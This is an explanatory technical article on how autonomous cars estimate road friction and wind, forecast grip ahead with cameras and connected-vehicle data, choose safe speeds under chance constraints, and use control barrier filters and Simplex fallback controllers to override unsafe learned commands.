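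The task was easier in these runs because the simulated car obeyed the same equations of motion as the controller's model, except for the tyres. Vaskov and colleagues therefore repeated a version of the test in CarSim, a more detailed vehicle simulator. The cost there was about 0.1 with the learned curve, compared with over 0.6 with the fixed snow curve. An earlier conference paper, *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Predictive Control for Trajectory Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), also reported a more than sixfold improvement in CarSim. On a processor similar to those in cars, the estimator and planner together took at most 43 milliseconds, within the 50 available.

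Vaskov and colleagues call their results inconclusive on their own because they come from one manoeuvre and one set of parameters. The manoeuvre also suits the estimator unusually well. Repeated swerves at 22 metres per second produce large sideways forces on the tyres, which ordinary driving does not, and driving straight across the snow would have provided almost no information about its friction.

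### Learning the whole vehicle model

The estimator of Vaskov and colleagues learns the tyre curve but models the rest of the car with an engineer's equations. In *Neural Network Vehicle Models for High-Performance Automated Driving* (*Science Robotics*, 2019), Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford University replaced the equations of motion with a neural network.

The network takes the car's current motion and commands, and a short history of both, and predicts how the motion will change. The history matters because the same steering at the same speed turns a car less on snow than on asphalt when the tyres are near their limit. A network trained on both surfaces can use this difference to predict the motion without calculating μ. In gentle driving, however, the histories on the two surfaces are nearly the same, so the network has the same identifiability problem as any other estimator.

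Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019) reports that the team trained the network on 200,000 trajectories from a physics model, combined with recorded driving at Thunderhill Raceway in California and on an icy test track near the Arctic Circle. An autonomous Audi TTS under a physics-based controller first matched the lap times of a skilled amateur driver over ten trials. The team then tested the network on an autonomous Volkswagen GTI at Thunderhill, where it performed about as well as the physics-based controller, although it had no explicit information about friction.

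On recorded or simulated data, the network did better than the physics model on both asphalt and snow, and its advantage was greatest when the data mixed the two. The mixed-data comparison favours the network, because the physics model used one average set of parameters (Spielberg, 2022, slides for *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*), and an average fits neither surface. A physics model with a working friction estimator would have been a stronger baseline.

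Spielberg, Brown and Gerdes later made a fairer comparison in *IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology*. They put the network inside a model predictive controller and compared it with the same kind of controller using a physics model tuned to each track. The network performed about as well on the high-friction track and better on the low-friction one. Spielberg reports that in a further test on an ice-racing course, with more variation in friction and higher speeds, the car followed its path to within 20 centimetres.

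The network learns offline, and on the road it adapts only through the recent motion it receives as input. The researchers told Stanford News that it does not perform well in conditions unlike those in its training data. Spielberg's thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling* (2021), explains that the network predicts with complete certainty even when it has no data for the situation. He also trained a network to estimate the model's uncertainty, so that the controller could avoid regions where the predictions were unreliable. The Gaussian process of Vaskov and colleagues already includes a variance that measures this uncertainty.

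In a Stanford experiment, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024, *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*) trained a small neural network to predict the sideways force of the front tyres on a full-size Toyota Supra. Once the car was in a steady drift, its average error in following the path was 55 per cent lower with the network than with the brush model. While the car was entering the drift, however, its average speed error was 49 per cent higher than with the brush model, and its error in sideslip, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, was 31 per cent higher. Less than 5 per cent of the training data came from that phase. This is worrying for a safety case because a controller needs accurate predictions at the start of a skid, when recorded data are scarce.

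Such data are also hard to collect. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing*, used a simulator because they judged it too dangerous to record unstable driving on a real vehicle. Building physical knowledge into the model can reduce the amount of data needed. A team including researchers at UT Austin restricted its learned tyre model to curves with a physically sensible shape. UT Austin's *Our ICRA 2023 outstanding paper award finalist highlighted by IEEE Spectrum Weekly* reports that less than three minutes of driving data was then enough for a modified Supra to drift at up to 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). Broadbent and colleagues, who did not restrict the curve in this way, used about 30 minutes of data.

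### Friction estimators in 2025 and 2026

Oeltjen and colleagues use neither tyre models nor training data. Their program compares the car's commanded motion with the motion its sensors measured, and treats a clear mismatch as a loss of grip. It then estimates μ as the largest horizontal acceleration observed while the tyres still held, divided by $g$. On a one-tenth-scale car, the estimates closely matched separate measurements of friction on two surfaces. The method is simple enough to run on almost any vehicle. However, it gives an upper limit on grip only after the car has lost some, which is acceptable on a racetrack but much less so on a country road.

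Ojala's FrictionMap works on recorded drives. It reconstructs the motion and tyre forces at each moment from measurements taken before and after it, then discards points where the slip was too small for the tyre to have reached its limit. At the remaining points it divides the horizontal force by the load to get μ, and it uses a Gaussian process to estimate μ on the road between them. In a simulated drive over patches of known friction, this gave more accurate values than common online estimators. Part of the advantage comes from using later measurements, which a car approaching a bend doesn't have, although other cars could use the resulting map.

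The online estimators in Ojala's comparison used Kalman filters, which repeatedly correct a prediction with new measurements. In gentle driving, noise can make their estimates of the friction coefficient μ drift. Some versions therefore stopped using a tyre's data to update μ whenever its slip was less than three times the uncertainty in that slip. This prevents the drift, but the car keeps using an old value of μ, which may have been estimated on a different surface.

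Estimators can also fail when there is almost no friction. *AI-Based Vehicle State Estimation Using Multi-Sensor Perception and Real-World Data* (2025) tested two estimators that use equations of motion. On a stretch with almost no friction, both got the size and even the sign of the sideslip angle wrong and held the car's speed at its last known value. The wheels no longer provided information about the car's movement. A friction estimator that needs the sideslip angle would then receive a false value just as the car lost grip.

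Knowing the wheel forces more precisely would help. *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review, describes a particle filter for electric cars with a motor in each wheel. The filter uses motor torques, wheel speeds and accelerations, so it needs no sensor inside the tyre.

### Estimating the wind

To estimate the wind, the car predicts its acceleration from the command and the expected resistance, measures the actual acceleration and attributes the difference to an outside force. A program that does this continuously is called a disturbance observer. If $\hat d_k$ is its estimate at step $k$, in metres per second squared, a simple version is

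$\hat d_{k+1} = \hat d_k + L\,\big(a_{\text{measured}} - a_{\text{predicted}} - \hat d_k\big)$

The prediction $a_{\text{predicted}}$ leaves out the disturbance, and $L$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the estimate follows the measurements. With $L$ at 0.02 and 100 updates a second, the observer captures 64 per cent of a sudden gust in half a second and 87 per cent in one second. A larger $L$ responds faster but passes more sensor noise to the controller. In the earlier example, a crosswind moved the car 11 centimetres sideways in half a second, so the car would drift while the observer's estimate was still incomplete.

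An observer can also estimate other unknown forces this way. Broadbent and colleagues used one to estimate the tyre forces on which they trained their network, and they suspect that the delay in its estimates contributed to the large errors at the start of the drift.

Once the observer has estimated the steady part of the wind, the controller can compensate for it. The remaining disturbance is closer to the random pushes in Schiffer and Janson's equation, which average to zero.

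The difference between predicted and measured acceleration does not identify its own cause. The headwind of 15 metres per second in the earlier example slowed a 1,500-kilogram car at 30 metres per second by an extra 0.3 m/s². Several other conditions would produce the same shortfall:

| Cause | Size that costs 0.3 m/s² |
|---|---|
| Uphill slope | 3 per cent |
| Extra load | 375 kg, when the car intends to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² |
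| Rolling resistance | a rise from 1 to 4 per cent of the car's weight, as loose snow might cause |

Whether a headwind, a slope or extra load is slowing the car hardly matters for the next command, because the motor has to supply the missing force in any case, but it matters for planning ahead. A headwind may stop once trees shelter the car, and a slope ends at the top of the hill, but extra load stays in the car. If the controller attributes the effect of a slope to wind, it will predict the wrong force on the descent, when gravity lengthens the braking distance.

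Each cause affects the car's measurements differently. An accelerometer responds to gravity as well as to changes in speed, so on a 3 per cent climb it reads about 0.3 m/s² more than the wheel speeds imply, whereas in a headwind the two agree. Braking can disturb this comparison because it tilts the car's body, and one degree of tilt changes the reading by 0.17 m/s². The effect of extra load grows with the commanded acceleration and almost vanishes at constant speed. Rolling resistance changes little with speed, while air resistance rises steeply. The car therefore needs data from varied speeds and commands to separate the causes.

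Estimating the quantities together also helps. *Segmented Estimation of Road Adhesion Coefficient Based on Multimodal Vehicle Dynamics* describes a Kalman filter that estimates friction, slope and sideways slope at the same time, and reports that it is significantly more accurate on sloping roads. The model of Vaskov and colleagues has no term for wind or slope, so a crosswind would probably distort its tyre curve.

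Confusing air resistance with tyre force can be dangerous on ice. Suppose the car brakes as hard as it can at 30 metres per second into the same headwind, on ice with a μ of 0.1. The tyres slow it at 0.98 m/s² and the air at another 0.53. An estimator that ignores air resistance, as Oeltjen and colleagues' does for their small car, divides the total deceleration by $g$ and gets a μ of 0.15. The predicted stopping distance from 50 km/h would then be 64 metres, but without the wind the car needs 98. The estimator therefore has to subtract the force of the air before it calculates μ, so the friction estimate depends on the wind estimate.

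## Choosing a safe speed when the grip ahead is uncertain

A car estimates friction from the road under its tyres, but it has to brake on the road ahead. On a wet road with a friction coefficient μ of 0.5, stopping from 80 km/h takes 50 metres of road that the tyres have not yet touched. If ice begins 20 metres ahead, even a perfect estimate of μ under the tyres gives no warning of it. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing* (2026) points out that, in racing cars, estimators such as Kalman filters detect a change of surface only after the car's motion has deviated. To choose a safe speed, the car needs a forecast of the friction ahead and a measure of how wrong that forecast could be.

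### Cameras, weather stations and other cars

A camera can capture the road ahead before the tyres reach it. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well camera images predict grip, using 1,538 kilometres of driving data from Finland. The car carried a camera and an optical sensor that estimates grip from the state of the surface. The team trained neural networks to predict the sensor's reading for each part of the camera image. On stretches of road held back for testing, the typical error was below 0.1, on a scale where dry asphalt scores about 0.82 and snow 0.3 to 0.4.

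For choosing a speed, the lower limit on grip matters more than the average error. Each network also predicted such a limit, which the actual grip should exceed 95 per cent of the time. On the test stretches, the four networks that predicted grip directly came fairly close, at 90 to 97 per cent, but some of those stretches lay only 55 metres from the training data. On a separate drive through wet and slushy conditions, the grip exceeded the limit only 68 to 83 per cent of the time. In about one in ten of the cases where the grip fell below the limit, the limit was too high by roughly 0.1 or more. If a car plans for a grip of 0.3 and the actual grip is 0.2, its braking distance is 50 per cent longer than planned.

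A fifth network classified the surface as dry, wet, snowy, icy or slushy, then looked up the range of grip recorded on that kind of surface. Its limit held 98 per cent of the time on the slushy drive, but only 89 per cent on a drive in the dark during snowfall. Its ranges on the test stretches were also about three times as wide as those of the best direct method, so a car using it would often drive more slowly than necessary.

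Knowing the kind of surface still leaves much of the friction uncertain. For *Experimental Study on Road Friction Variation and Stopping Distance Uncertainty* (2022), Karyotakis, Yang and colleagues repeatedly braked test cars hard enough to trigger the anti-lock braking system (ABS). On wet asphalt with summer tyres, μ averaged 1.02 in stops from 60 km/h, twice the rough figure of 0.5 for a wet road. On packed snow, μ still differed by up to 0.09 between stops in one area with the same car, the same tyres and similar starting speeds. If μ varies between 0.30 and 0.38, a car at 55 km/h needs 31 to 40 metres to stop, and a forecast for the whole stretch cannot remove that variation.

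Weather data are much coarser. According to DATEX II's *Digital Winter* (2023), Sweden has 790 road weather stations for 100,000 kilometres of road, or one for every 127 kilometres. The Swedish Transport Administration therefore also buys friction data from Volvo and from Nira Dynamics, a Volkswagen subsidiary. ETSC's *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025) reports a total of 300 million measurement points, at a cost of 7 million kronor (€635,000) a year.

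Friction reports from other cars have the same weakness as a car's own estimates. Luleå University of Technology's *New research enables private cars to inform the Swedish Transport Administration* (2026) calls data from ABS braking highly reliable, but another car must first have braked hard enough to trigger ABS on the same stretch. Other in-car systems cover more road and provide data earlier, but with greater uncertainty. The Swedish agency planned to use the data that winter mainly to check how well its anti-icing treatment had worked, with real-time use possible later. Iowa DOT's *Using Connected Vehicle Data to Enhance Winter Safety* (2024) says friction data may not be worth their cost where few connected cars drive.

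A map could combine many such reports. Mitrovich, Gao and Beal divide the road into rectangles and store a friction value and a confidence interval for each, which a speed planner could use directly. In Ojala's simulated drive, the FrictionMap estimates had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the online estimators. The map's estimates were less accurate where the road surface changed, which is where an approaching car most needs them. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply throughout, and Ojala expects worse results from ordinary driving.

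Combining sources of friction estimates helps because their weaknesses differ. In the simulations in *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates* (2021), neither tyre-based estimates nor camera classification was good enough alone for a planner that adapts to grip, but together they gave nearly optimal behaviour.

### A friction forecast with a variance

In *Friction-Aware Speed Planning with Gaussian Process Uncertainty and Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, a 2026 preprint from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, Karyotakis, Murgovski and colleagues use such a forecast to choose a speed. They model friction along the road as a Gaussian process, in which the values of μ at different positions are correlated, and build this model in three steps.

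1. The camera identifies the surface, and each surface has a range of plausible friction. For a damp road the range is 0.6 to 1.0. The midpoint, 0.8, becomes the mean. The standard deviation is 0.10, so that the range contains 95 per cent of the probability.
2. Fewer pixels cover the distant road, so confidence in the camera falls steadily with distance. The program divides the standard deviation by this confidence. Where confidence has dropped to 60 per cent, 0.10 becomes 0.17.
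3. Nearby points have similar friction. The correlation is 0.48 between points 15 metres apart and 0.14 between points 30 metres apart. The team chose this rate of decline from braking data recorded at the Hällered test track in Sweden.

The third step determines how much the car's own measurements can help. With these correlations, even a perfect measurement of μ under the tyres would reduce the standard deviation by only 12 per cent at 15 metres ahead and by 1 per cent at 30 metres. These figures probably understate the value of a measurement, because the model cannot represent a camera error that affects a whole stretch of road. If the camera has misclassified ice as wet asphalt, for example, one tyre slip should reduce confidence in its estimates for the whole stretch.

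In all their speed-planning tests, Karyotakis and colleagues assumed that the car had no friction measurements from the road ahead, so the variance came entirely from the camera's range and confidence. The method can use such measurements, but the team left online updating for future work.

### The chance constraint on stopping

Friction removes energy from a braking car. Over a distance $L$, a car that brakes at the limit loses an energy per kilogram of

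$W = g\displaystyle\int_0^L \mu(s)\,ds$

To slow from speed $v_0$ to a target speed $v_f$ within that distance, it must lose at least $\tfrac12(v_0^2 - v_f^2)$. Because μ is a Gaussian process, $W$ has a normal distribution, with a mean $m_W$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_W$ that the program can calculate. The probability of failing to slow down in time is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when

$v_0^2 \le v_f^2 + 2\,(m_W - z\,\sigma_W)$

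Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations that matches the allowed risk (1.28 for 10 per cent and 2.33 for 1 per cent). This is a chance constraint, so the car must slow down in time with at least a stated probability. It is a single limit on speed, which a computer can check quickly.

Model predictive control plans only a short way ahead, here 10 metres in half-metre steps. A car at 70 km/h covers that distance in half a second. If the plan didn't account for the road beyond that, the car could keep its speed until the obstacle was 10 metres away. Karyotakis and colleagues therefore apply the chance constraint at the end of the plan, where the car's speed must be low enough for it to slow down over the road that remains. Within the 10 metres, a lower bound on μ at each point limits how hard the planner can command the car to brake. Each round of planning took 20 to 30 milliseconds on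 average on a laptop processor.

The same planner can follow another vehicle if it adds the front car's stopping distance to the current gap and subtracts a required standstill gap. It can also subtract a few metres for the delay before the brakes act.

### How well the failure rate matched the allowed risk

The team tested the method on a detailed simulated model of a Volvo EX40. In the first test, the car approached a point on a damp road and had to slow to 5 km/h over the last 30 metres. They ran this test 1,000 times at each risk level, with randomly drawn friction.

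| Allowed risk | Failures | Speed before braking | Average speed at the target in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 57.5 km/h | 9.9 km/h |
| 5% | 3.2% | 59.5 km/h | 13.1 km/h |
| 10% | 6.2% | 60.5 km/h | 13.7 km/h |
| 50% | 35.3% | 64.5 km/h | 16.1 km/h |

The car failed slightly less often than the setting allowed, partly because the planner also penalised harsh braking and so slowed down early. Reducing the risk from 10 to 1 per cent lowered the speed by only 3 km/h. These results support the derivation and the planner, but not the forecast, because the simulator drew the friction from the distribution the planner assumed.

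In the second test, the car followed another one from snow (mean μ of 0.4) onto ice (mean μ of 0.2), with an allowed risk of 10 per cent. A run failed if the gap became shorter than the required standstill gap, even without a collision. When the planner assumed that the front car had the highest plausible grip, 10.8 per cent of runs failed. When it assumed only average grip, and so underestimated the front car's braking, 89.7 per cent failed.

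Karyotakis and colleagues also tried a simpler controller, which keeps a distance similar to that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety but calculates it from friction bounds. When both controllers allowed for brake delay, the simple one failed in 0.6 per cent of runs and the chance-constrained one in 7.7 per cent. The simple controller's gap was only 1.6 metres longer when the front car began to brake. Karyotakis and colleagues consider this result too cautious for a 10 per cent risk setting, but so many fewer failures seem worth an extra 1.6 metres. They argue more convincingly that the simple controller's risk is hard to set, since raising the allowed risk from 10 to 20 per cent increased its failures tenfold, to 6 per cent.

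The guarantee also assumes that the camera identifies the surface correctly and that the real friction follows the forecast distribution. The Finnish results from the slushy drive make this doubtful.

### A worked example at 50 metres

Suppose the car in the rain detects 50 metres of free road, and friction is the same along all of it. The car's forecast for μ is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.08. If we ignore reaction time, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is $\sqrt{2\mu g \times 50}$.

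At the mean friction, the maximum speed is 22 metres per second (80 km/h), but the car would fail to stop half the time. For a risk of 1 per cent, it must plan for a μ 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or 0.31, which limits it to 17.5 metres per second (63 km/h). For a risk of one in a million, it must plan for a μ 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, or 0.12, and the speed falls to about 11 metres per second (39 km/h).

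The last figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the distribution's tail, the part far from the mean. Two small changes to the forecast illustrate this. In the first, one in a thousand wet-looking roads is really ice with a μ of 0.1. In the second, friction on a wet road never falls below 0.3, so every lower value in the normal distribution becomes 0.3.

| Allowed risk | Normal distribution | With rare ice | Never below 0.3 |
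|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63 km/h | 63 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 1 in 10,000 | 51 km/h | 36 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 39 km/h | 36 km/h | 62 km/h |

All three forecasts permit the same speed at a risk of 1 per cent, but at one in a million the highest permitted speed is 1.7 times the lowest. At that lower risk, the normal distribution permits 39 km/h, which may be too slow or too fast. If friction never falls below 0.3, the car could safely drive much faster. If the rare ice exists, the car needs 60 metres to stop on it and has only 50, so the real risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the stated figure.

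Ordinary test data can hardly show which tail is right. If ice appears on one wet-looking road in a thousand, a test on 300 such roads has a 74 per cent chance of including no icy roads. To show from stops alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures are rarer than one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent stops without a failure. Sweden's 300 million measurement points are enough in number, but they are not independent, because many come from the same roads in the same weather.

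The permitted speed also depends on how friction is correlated along the road. If μ has the same standard deviation of 0.08 at each point but varies along the road as Karyotakis and colleagues assume, good patches partly compensate for bad ones, and the permitted speed at a one-in-a-million risk rises from 39 to 54 km/h. But if a camera misidentifies the surface, it is wrong about all 50 metres at once, so the errors don't average out.

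A chance constraint also treats all failures alike, regardless of severity. If μ is 0.30 instead of 0.31, a car travelling at 63 km/h hits the obstacle at 13 km/h. On ice, it hits at 52 km/h. One alternative that takes severity into account is conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for decisions at intersections without traffic lights. Someone still has to specify what the worst cases are and how often they occur.

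### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case planner uses the lowest friction the designer considers possible, so it needs no probabilities. In the 50-metre example, it permits 36 km/h if the lowest μ is 0.1 and 62 km/h if it is 0.3. The designer still has to make a judgement about rare conditions, but expresses it as a single number that others can check and dispute.

The main drawback is slower travel. On a 10-kilometre road with such short views throughout, driving at 36 instead of 63 km/h adds about seven minutes. *Road Friction Aware Adaptive Cruise Control using Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Crnic and Koutsoftas, 2025) presents a cruise control built on friction bounds of this kind, and Karyotakis and colleagues describe its behaviour as markedly conservative. Even this controller may relax its safety distance, at a penalty, when a sudden loss of grip leaves no plan that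 meets every limit, so a "worst-case" design does not guarantee that the car always keeps the calculated gap.

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a compromise in which the planner computes two plans at once, one for the expected road and one for an event such as a sudden drop in friction. Both plans begin with the same command, so the car can still switch to the second if the event occurs. The car has to slow down only where the second plan would otherwise fail. The designer must choose the emergency friction value in advance, so the method does not cover ice more slippery than that value.

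Driving slowly also creates a danger from behind. Suppose the cautious car travels at 36 km/h on a road where others drive at 80, and a driver approaching from behind first sees it from 50 metres away. With a response time of 1.7 seconds and μ at 0.5, that driver needs a gap of 36 metres to slow to the same speed, which leaves 14 metres to spare. If the road really is as icy as the low speed allows for, with μ at 0.1, the driver needs 97 metres and hits the slow car.

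A planner that checks only whether it can stop ignores the risk of being hit from behind. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver behind would be at fault, but the passengers would still be in a crash. If the planner added this risk to the risk of failing to stop, the safest speed could be higher than the worst-case bound permits. How much higher would depend on other drivers' speed and attentiveness, which the car would also have to estimate.

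Lowering the speed limit for all traffic would let a cautious car slow down for possible ice without becoming an obstacle to the drivers behind. The Aurora Program's *Assessment of Connected Vehicle Friction Measurement Data* (2024) proposes using friction data from connected cars to help road authorities set variable speed limits. Nira Dynamics, which led the project, sells such data and so had an interest in finding uses for it.

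## Overriding the learner when a command would be unsafe

A learned policy may command more speed than the road allows, so the control loop includes a safety filter. The filter must check each command within milliseconds, and the check must protect the car for the next several seconds. Control barrier functions are a common way to build this check.

### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function $h$ gives every state a number, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative otherwise. The number measures how much margin the car has left. The filter accepts a command $u$ in state $x$ only if

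$\dot h(x,u) \ge -a\,h(x)$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $a$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly when $h$ is large, but only slowly near the limit and not at all at $h = 0$. With $a$ at 0.5 per second, the car can lose at most 39 per cent of its remaining margin each second, so the margin never reaches zero.

If a command fails the check, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes. For many vehicle models, finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step. In Schiffer and Janson's one-dimensional system, the filter simply clips the command. But $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if every state has at least one command that passes.

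### Cruise control as an example

Capone and colleagues apply the condition to a car that follows another. Their function is

$h = z - 1.8\,v$

where $z$ is the gap in metres and $v$ is the speed of the rear car in metres per second. The state is safe if the gap is at least as long as the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. If the front car drives at a constant speed $v_0$, the gap changes at the rate $v_0 - v$, so $\dot h = (v_0 - v) - 1.8\,\dot v$. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on acceleration:

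$\dot v \le \dfrac{a\,h - (v - v_0)}{1.8}$

Suppose the rear car travels at 24 m/s (86 km/h), the front car travels at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and $a$ is 0.5. At a gap of 80 metres, $h$ is 36.8 metres and the acceleration limit is 4.7 m/s², so the filter allows even brisk acceleration. At 60 metres the limit is −0.9 m/s², so the car must brake at 0.9 m/s² or harder, whatever the learner proposes.

The table below shows this car closing in on the one in front while the learner keeps commanding 24 metres per second. The filter brakes only as hard as the condition requires. With good grip, the gap never falls below 25 metres, which is 1.8 seconds at the front car's speed. The last column repeats the calculation for ice with μ at 0.1, where the tyres cannot brake harder than 1.0 m/s².

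| $a$ (per second) | Gap when the filter starts to brake | Hardest braking required | Smallest gap on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93 m | 1.1 m/s² | 25 m |
| 0.5 | 63 m | 1.9 m/s² | 10 m |
| 1 | 53 m | 2.7 m/s² | 1 m |
| 2 | 48 m | 3.4 m/s² | collision at 9 km/h |

All four settings of $a$ would have looked equally safe on a dry road, but each at some point requires more braking than ice allows, so for a while no command passes the check. With $a$ at 0.2, the filter acts early enough for the car to recover. With $a$ at 2, it starts braking when the car is 48 metres behind the one ahead, but the car needs 51 metres to avoid a collision.

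The cruise-control model of Capone and colleagues cannot reproduce this failure because it has no term for tyre grip and its front car never brakes. A gap of 1.8 seconds is ample if both cars brake equally hard, but not if only the rear car is on ice. At 90 km/h that gap is 45 metres. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require 308 metres with the rear car on ice and the front car on dry road.

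### How an uncertainty set tightens the condition

So far, the filter has used the true acceleration that each command produces. A learning car has only an estimate, so the filter subtracts the largest plausible error:

$\hat{\dot h}(x,u) - E(x,u) \ge -a\,h(x)$

Here $\hat{\dot h}$ is the predicted rate of change and $E$ is the error bound. Capone and colleagues get both from a Gaussian process. Their $E$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, multiplied by how steeply $h$ changes with the state and by a factor for the desired confidence. If the real error stays within $E$, every command that passes the tightened check also passes the original one.

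At the gap of 60 metres, the car had to brake at 0.9 m/s². Suppose a tailwind may also push it forward at up to 0.3 m/s², and because its load is unknown, the brakes may deliver between 80 and 120 per cent of the commanded deceleration. To be sure of slowing enough, the car has to command $(0.9 + 0.3)/0.8$, or 1.5 m/s². The possible error from the wind is the same whatever the car commands, while the possible error from the brakes grows with the command.

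If the uncertainty about how the car responds to commands is too large, no command passes the filter. Suppose the data show only that the brakes deliver between −20 and 220 per cent of the commanded braking. In the worst case, pressing the brake pedal speeds the car up, and pressing it harder speeds the car up more. The filter then has no command it can verify as safe to substitute for the learner's, even if the real brakes work perfectly.

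Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, give a condition that rules this out. For a car with a single command, it is

$|\hat b| > \beta\,\sigma_b$

where $\hat b$ is the estimated effect of one unit of the command on $\dot h$, $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. When the condition holds, a larger command in the safe direction gains more than its uncertainty takes away, so some sufficiently strong command always passes.

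The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On an empty road, a coasting car can pass the check no matter how little it has learned about its brakes. Castañeda and colleagues want the condition to hold at all times, even when nothing is near, because the car may later approach another vehicle and have no command that passes.

### Collecting data until a command passes

When no command passes, Capone and colleagues' algorithm temporarily adds the error bound instead of subtracting it. It then picks the command that would increase $h$ the most if the model's errors were all favourable. The margin grows if the command works as hoped; otherwise, the measurement shows that the prediction was too optimistic and shrinks the error bound. The idea comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function with few trials.

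The car has to learn enough before it reaches the safety boundary. Capone and colleagues assume a known limit on how fast the state can change. They use this limit to calculate the minimum time to the boundary, and space the measurements to fit within that time. For example, if $h$ is 10 metres and can fall by at most 20 metres per second, the boundary is at least half a second away. Collecting 100 measurements by then requires one every 5 milliseconds. They prove that a finite number of measurements is enough, with a stated probability, because uncertainty shrinks faster than the confidence factor grows.

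In their simulation, a car without a prior model of its motion tried to reach 24 metres per second behind another car. Often no command passed at first, but after about 6 seconds one always did, and $h$ stayed positive for the whole 100 seconds. The proof can require many more measurements than necessary, so the simulation used a fixed interval of 0.00001 between measurements, presumably in seconds. That would be 100,000 measurements a second, a thousand times the rate of the friction estimator of Vaskov and colleagues. In further runs from 100 random starting points, the method sometimes failed when sampling was slow, though less often than random commands did.

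At 24 metres per second, a car travels 144 metres in six seconds. A car with no model would also not know which command slows it down, so the optimistic choice could be full throttle. No manufacturer would start without a model, since even a crude one shows that braking slows the car. The method seems more useful as a last resort for a car whose model has become unreliable.

Castañeda and colleagues try to keep the car out of this situation. Their algorithm monitors the feasibility condition, and whenever the condition comes close to failing, the car brakes briefly and records the result. They simulated a car with uncertain mass and rolling resistance. It started at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a car travelling at 14, and its target speed was 24. The car became unsafe when the filter used an inaccurate model. It also became unsafe when the filter learned at regular intervals without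 test braking, because data collected while the car was trying to speed up contained little information about braking. With test braking, the car stayed safe throughout. If the algorithm started with informative data about braking, no test braking was needed.

Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that braking from time to time on an open road makes the drive worse. On a slippery road, it may also mislead the car, because a gentle test satisfies the feasibility condition as easily on snow as on asphalt. The theory puts no limit on the force at the wheels, so it assumes that a strong enough command is always available.

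Capone and colleagues limit the commands, but they assume that in every state some command satisfies the true condition with a margin. More data can resolve uncertainty about the brakes, but if a car on ice is already too close, no command in the permitted range would be safe even if μ were known exactly.

### Simplex and a simpler controller in reserve

Unlike a barrier filter, which alters individual commands but leaves the learner in charge, the Simplex architecture transfers control from the learner to a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. Lui Sha described the architecture in 2001 as a way to tolerate faults in complex software.

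*SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu, Sha and colleagues, 2020) adapts the architecture to a car whose speed control must cope with changing roads and weather. The high-performance controller can be almost anything, including a neural network that nobody has fully verified. The fallback is an L1 adaptive controller, which predicts how the car's speed and wheel speed should change, compares this with the sensor readings and attributes the difference to an unmodelled force. A headwind or a slightly wrong friction value would show up in this difference. The controller then cancels the slowly varying part of the force.

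The safety limit applies to wheel slip, which Mao and colleagues measure as the difference between the car's speed and the rolling speed of its wheels. Their tyre model is linear, so more slip always produces more force. A real tyre's force peaks and then falls as slip increases, so the designer's slip limit for each surface must keep the car in the range where the linear model is roughly right.

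A monitor estimates the unmodelled forces while the learner drives. The fallback controller takes over if the estimate exceeds what normal conditions could produce. It also takes over if the errors in speed and wheel speed are still growing when they reach the edge of a safety envelope, inside which the slip stays below its limit. After each switch, whichever controller takes over has to stay in charge for a minimum time, half a second in one test, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make the car unstable.

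The fallback has stored models for familiar surfaces such as dry road, wet road and snow. On an unfamiliar surface, it learns a new model from the last few seconds of data. Learning runs continuously in the background, so a model should be ready when the fallback needs it.

The tests used AutoRally, a research platform, with simulation parameters taken from a truck at one-fifth scale. On grass, at a target speed of 15 metres per second, the fallback followed its target and stayed below the slip limit. Without the adaptive part, the vehicle lost control. The other test took it from dirt to grass to snow, for which it had no stored model:

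1. The vehicle had a target speed of 12 metres per second on dirt and 10 on grass.
2. Seven metres before the snow, the target dropped to 1 metre per second.
3. On the snow, the program used the first 2 seconds of data to learn a new model.
4. It updated the fallback controller with this model and raised the target to 3.9 metres per second.

The slip stayed within its limits throughout. An earlier version of the fallback, which adapted but did not learn a new model, failed on the snow.

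These tests are good evidence that a fallback for one surface may not work on another, but weak evidence for the whole architecture. Only the fallback controlled the vehicle, so the tests did not include a handover from a learning controller. The vehicle drove straight on flat ground, and Mao and colleagues do not report varying the wind. They also assumed that sensors would detect the snow accurately in advance, so the vehicle could slow down before reaching it.

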